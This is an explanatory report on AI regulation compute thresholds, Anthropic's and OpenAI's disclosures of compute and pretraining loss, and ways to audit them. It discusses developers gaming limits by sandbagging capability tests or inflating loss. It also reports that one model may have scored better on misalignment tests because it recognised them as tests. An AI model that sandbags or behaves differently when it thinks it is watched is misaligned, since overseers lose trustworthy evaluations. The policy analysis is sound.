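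California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't reset it by renaming a modified model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a law on advanced AI.

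One gap in California's definition is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a company uses 3×10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then 5×10²⁵ to train a smaller one on the large model's answers. Much of the smaller model's ability comes from the larger one. SB 53 doesn't mention the larger model's compute, so the company could report only 5×10²⁵. In Europe, the compute used to generate the answers would count, but it is less clear that the compute used to train the larger model would.

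None of these totals includes test-time compute. Failed experiments probably don't count either, even if a developer needed hundreds of them to find an efficient way to train the final model.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These included models that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that people usually overestimated the compute behind its models, and that many had used far less than 10²⁶. He later clarified that the figures included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

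Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

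The disclosure is vague and hard to check, as claims about secret numbers usually are. "Most" could be true if the company released seven small models and five enormous ones. Anthropic didn't list the models or give their compute totals. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, pointed out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

Anthropic also had reasons to want people to believe its disclosure. The disclosure supports the company's request, made since June, to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, and it makes the company look efficient to its new shareholders. But a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law. METR's work also provides some independent support, because METR had seen Anthropic's internal compute figures when it concluded in November that growth in training compute did not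 explain the company's faster progress.

### Why outsiders overestimated

Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. They can guess the number of parameters from the price of using the model, because larger models cost more to run. They can then guess the number of tokens by assuming that the developer chose an efficient ratio of tokens to parameters.

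Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10²⁶ operations to train, which corresponds to about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, he suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7×10²⁵ operations.

Together, these two seemingly small changes lower the estimate by a factor of four. If a model has N parameters and trains on r tokens per parameter, the formula becomes 6 × r × N², so the factor by which N is wrong is squared in the estimate. Here the lower parameter count halves the estimate, and the lower ratio halves it again.

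Someone who knew the number of chips and the length of the training run could still misestimate the compute by a factor of two, because chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Nesov's original estimate assumed 8-bit training, and he now leans towards 16-bit.

These errors matter because governments plan with outside estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (both 90% ranges). If the compute estimates behind such forecasts are typically four times too high, and the largest runs grow fourfold each year, the forecasts put each crossing about a year too early. Kaplan's account would justify a larger correction for the 10²⁶ threshold, since developers that keep finding more efficient methods may have little reason to cross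 it.

### What this does to the thresholds

California's SB 53 covers a company once it has trained, or started to train, one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But the main duties, including the transparency report and the summary of risks from internal use, apply only to the company's frontier models, meaning those above that threshold. The law could therefore cover a company but not its most capable model, if that model was trained with less compute. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but it does so voluntarily for any model below the threshold.

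The EU's threshold works better. A model that used 6×10²⁵ operations is well above it, and even one that used 2×10²⁵ would exceed it. But better algorithms will make this threshold less effective too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that requires 9×10²⁵ operations this year would require 1.5×10²⁵ next year and 2.5×10²⁴ the year after, well below the EU's threshold. The most capable models may stay above it, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to make better models. But companies a year or two behind could reproduce today's dangerous abilities without crossing it.

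Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules aimed at the scale of pretraining would come under strain as pretraining slowed and companies turned to models that reason for longer when they answer. Progress in pretraining has since sped up, but the rules are under strain anyway because this progress doesn't require a proportionate increase in operations.

### Thresholds as a first filter

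The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to identify which models to examine more closely. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, so a regulator can get notice before the model exists, which no test of ability allows. An operation count also doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to elicit the model's skills.

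Compute thresholds also exempt small companies. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations cost about $210 million and 10²⁵ about $21 million. Few university groups or start-ups would cross even the lower threshold by accident.

It is much worse for a compute threshold to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one, because officials may never look at the dangerous model, while the developer of the harmless one only has to do some paperwork and testing. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the initial duties light, and Anthropic's request for 10²⁵ makes sense on those grounds. A lower threshold does mean officials have more files to read, perhaps hundreds by 2028 if the forecasts are roughly right.

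A threshold could also move with the frontier, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expected this rule to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which is the kind of number developers keep secret. The rule would also miss small, efficient models just when they became most important.

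Company-based triggers avoid the need to count operations for each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating the largest developers as organisations, using a measure such as their spending on AI research. SB 53 does this in part through its $500 million revenue test, but applies that test in addition to the compute threshold.

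A developer's spending is much easier to see than the compute used for one model. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. That would have paid for almost 50 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the prices above. A company that spends this much is clearly not a small developer, even if all its models are under the compute threshold. Spending is also a better test than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it has any customers.

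A company-based trigger would miss a small firm that distilled or stole a strong model. It could also impose duties for every minor model a large company makes, unless the law limited those duties to models close to the company's best.

**Capability triggers** are based on what a model can do, which is what the law is meant to address. A rule could cover any model that scores above a certain level on a broad index of benchmarks, or that passes a particular test of hacking skill. The Commission can already consider a model's capabilities when it designates one below 10²⁵. But testing takes place after training, and the developer has a reason not to elicit a score that would bring new duties.

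Spending or compute thresholds work better when combined with capability tests. The threshold could determine which companies must report, and a capability test could then determine how strict the requirements for each model are. A developer that sandbagged the test by deliberately scoring low would still have to give a regulator its list of models, and an inspector could then choose one and repeat the test.

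### Checking a compute figure

An auditor can fairly easily check the compute for a training run that the developer discloses. The auditor would check the parameter and token counts against the chip-hours in the cluster's logs, and the chip-hours against electricity or cloud bills. The developer could also save checkpoints during training and let the auditor rerun a few randomly chosen stretches. If the rerun produced nearly the same weights, the records for those stretches would very likely be genuine. Embedded evaluators with access to the logs could do much of this in days, and they would not need great precision to tell 6×10²⁵ operations from 10²⁶.

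Proving that there was no other run is much harder. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of everything it runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data. They designed the database to check how much compute goes to research on making AI more capable. They concede that determined cheating could defeat a basic version, but argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

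An error of 6% would be too large for enforcing a threshold, though it would be excellent for describing a company's priorities. If 6% of Anthropic's $10 billion in quarterly spending could escape notice, the missing $600 million would pay for nearly three runs of 10²⁶ operations. An auditor looking for a hidden run would therefore have to watch for thousands of chips working closely together for weeks, as well as check the total.

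Anthropic has started to volunteer some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, and says that embedded evaluators will verify these figures at Anthropic. A regulator can't determine from a share of total compute whether one model crossed a legal threshold. But if the evaluators can see the underlying logs, they could also confirm each model's total compute and publish only whether it was above or below 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

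### Pretraining loss

Even a perfectly verified operation count only measures how much computation a developer used to train a model. Pretraining loss is closer to a measure of the result. It is the average error of the model's text predictions after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss. An evaluator gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. This average is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, meaning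 the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The score depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-character passage is 250. If its tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 1.0 per token. A tokeniser that uses longer pieces might produce 200 tokens, and an equally good prediction of the passage would then have a loss of 1.25 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.25 in both cases, so comparisons between companies should use loss per character or per byte.

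The choice of text matters just as much. Computer code is easier to predict than a poem because it is full of brackets and repeated names. A model also predicts text better when it resembles the model's training data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). The test text was a fixed sample from the company's own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure that developers could use to set shared safety limits. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

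overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. These losses mean that the probability a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model. Pachocki linked a loss of about 0.76 to the start of OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

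Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 凤凰网, METR considered anything from four to ten times plausible and found no comparable acceleration in the models' scores on a broad index of capabilities.

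The second line covers only about nine months, so a few models determine its slope. The first line also combines two different periods. Most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within four months of each other, and there was then almost no change for more than two years.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. He also mentions a concern that the series may not correct for the tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

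That change could have made the acceleration look larger than it was. If the new tokeniser cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would have been about 0.86 on GPT-4's tokens. Models would then have improved somewhat during the long stretch when scores looked flat. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again. Another possible cause is that AI tools wrote some of the code in OpenAI's sample. Newer models might predict that code unusually well because they learned from similar code.

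Anthropic's data also help. On December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki with the company's own losses. 凤凰网 lists these losses along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Claude model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
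| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 (strongest released model) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model (September 2026) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but they aren't directly comparable because the companies used different text and possibly different units. The trends within each series are more informative. From the first Claude model in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026, which scored 0.250, to the November internal model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, or about 2.4 times as fast. This may overstate the change, because the later comparison starts with an announced model and ends with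 an unannounced one. Anthropic's figures support an acceleration, but one much smaller than sevenfold.

The last rows of the table are also the best figures any company has published on the gap between its public and internal models. The strongest internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's public models gained 7.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September, so at that pace the lead equals nearly three months of progress. Epoch AI measures a slower pace of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since late 2024, at which the lead is about six months. Either is a substantial lead, though perhaps smaller than readers imagined when Mills' sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful". The scores come from Anthropic, which tested the Claude models in their best internal configurations, so someone using the public Fable 5.2 might see a different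 gap.

### The same loss with different abilities

Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He illustrates this with OpenAI's models, combining their published losses with their scores on Anthropic's index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

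GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points, about a year of progress on Epoch AI's trend. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Outsiders can check the right-hand column, because they could query all of these models. Epoch AI's public index gives o1 a score of 142.67, very close to Anthropic's. It gives o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so Anthropic's 149 is just above that interval. The two indexes don't have to agree exactly, and a two-point difference doesn't affect the argument.

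The Claude series shows the same thing. Three successive Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the whole frontier was improving on Epoch AI's index.

Outsiders can estimate progress at a fixed loss without companies' private data, because some developers of open-weight models publish the pretrained version as well as the finished one. Anyone can measure the pretrained version's loss on a chosen text and compare it with the finished model's score on the index. Repeating this for models with similar losses but different release dates would show how much the training after pretraining had improved. Outsiders could reproduce every number, but the result might not carry over to the leading companies, which probably spend far more on reinforcement learning.

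*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki had accepted that his measure leaves out advances made after pretraining. He also acknowledged that companies are difficult to compare, that loss is only weakly linked to any particular danger, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. But unlike an index, loss can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, when there is still time to prepare safeguards, and it remains useful after models reach full marks on a set of tests.

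A low loss is therefore good evidence that a company has a strong base model, but weak evidence of what the finished model can do. A high loss is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### How a developer could game it

Developers could distort loss in either direction. A company that wanted to impress investors could lower its loss by training on text very similar to the test. Kaplan worries about the opposite case, in which a legal limit depends on loss and companies would want theirs to look worse.

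Making loss worse costs a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for text prediction. Kaplan mentions changing how training slows down near the end, adding other training goals, or leaving the test text in a format the model handles badly as ways to do this. Reinforcement learning could repair the damage later. A company would have to make its product worse or lie about the result to lower a model's score on a capability index, and auditors could catch a lie more easily.

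Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that could never write the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. If a model gives one in every thousand correct tokens a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, each of those tokens has a loss of about 34.5, which adds roughly 0.035 to the average. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model.

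An auditor could find this trick by looking at the losses for individual tokens. Larsen and colleagues also suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. They warn that some cases have no clear answer, because a company might have a good technical reason to train its models on something other than predicting the next token, which would raise the loss without any intention to cheat.

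Kaplan adds that a limit on loss could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it thought it was being tested.

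### Making a loss series checkable

Most of the doubts about these two series come from the test text, so someone other than the developers should choose it. A third party could collect new code, prose and scientific writing after a model finished training, and keep it secret until the measurement. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily build a shared dataset. The dataset should be large enough to give narrow error margins, and results should appear separately for each type of text, since progress on code alone might reflect a change in the training data.

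The developer would report the loss per byte, name the tokeniser, and give the date each model finished pretraining. Release dates can mislead, because a company may hold one model for a year and release the next within weeks. The developer should also commit to the weights of every large pretrained model it has, including those it never releases. Otherwise it could omit its best model to stay under a limit, or disappointing ones to make the trend look steeper.

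The same third party should run several open-weight models on the same text and publish their losses. Once it retires the text, anyone could repeat those measurements and confirm that the scale was accurate. The open-weight results would also show whether a sudden fall in loss came from the closed models or from something peculiar about the text.

Measuring the closed models would take little time. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4×10¹⁸ operations to read 10 million tokens, which is less than three hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. An embedded evaluator could do it without taking the weights out of the building. Short passages are enough, so a later version of FlashProve might be able to prove the result, provided it covered token probabilities and not just the most likely token.
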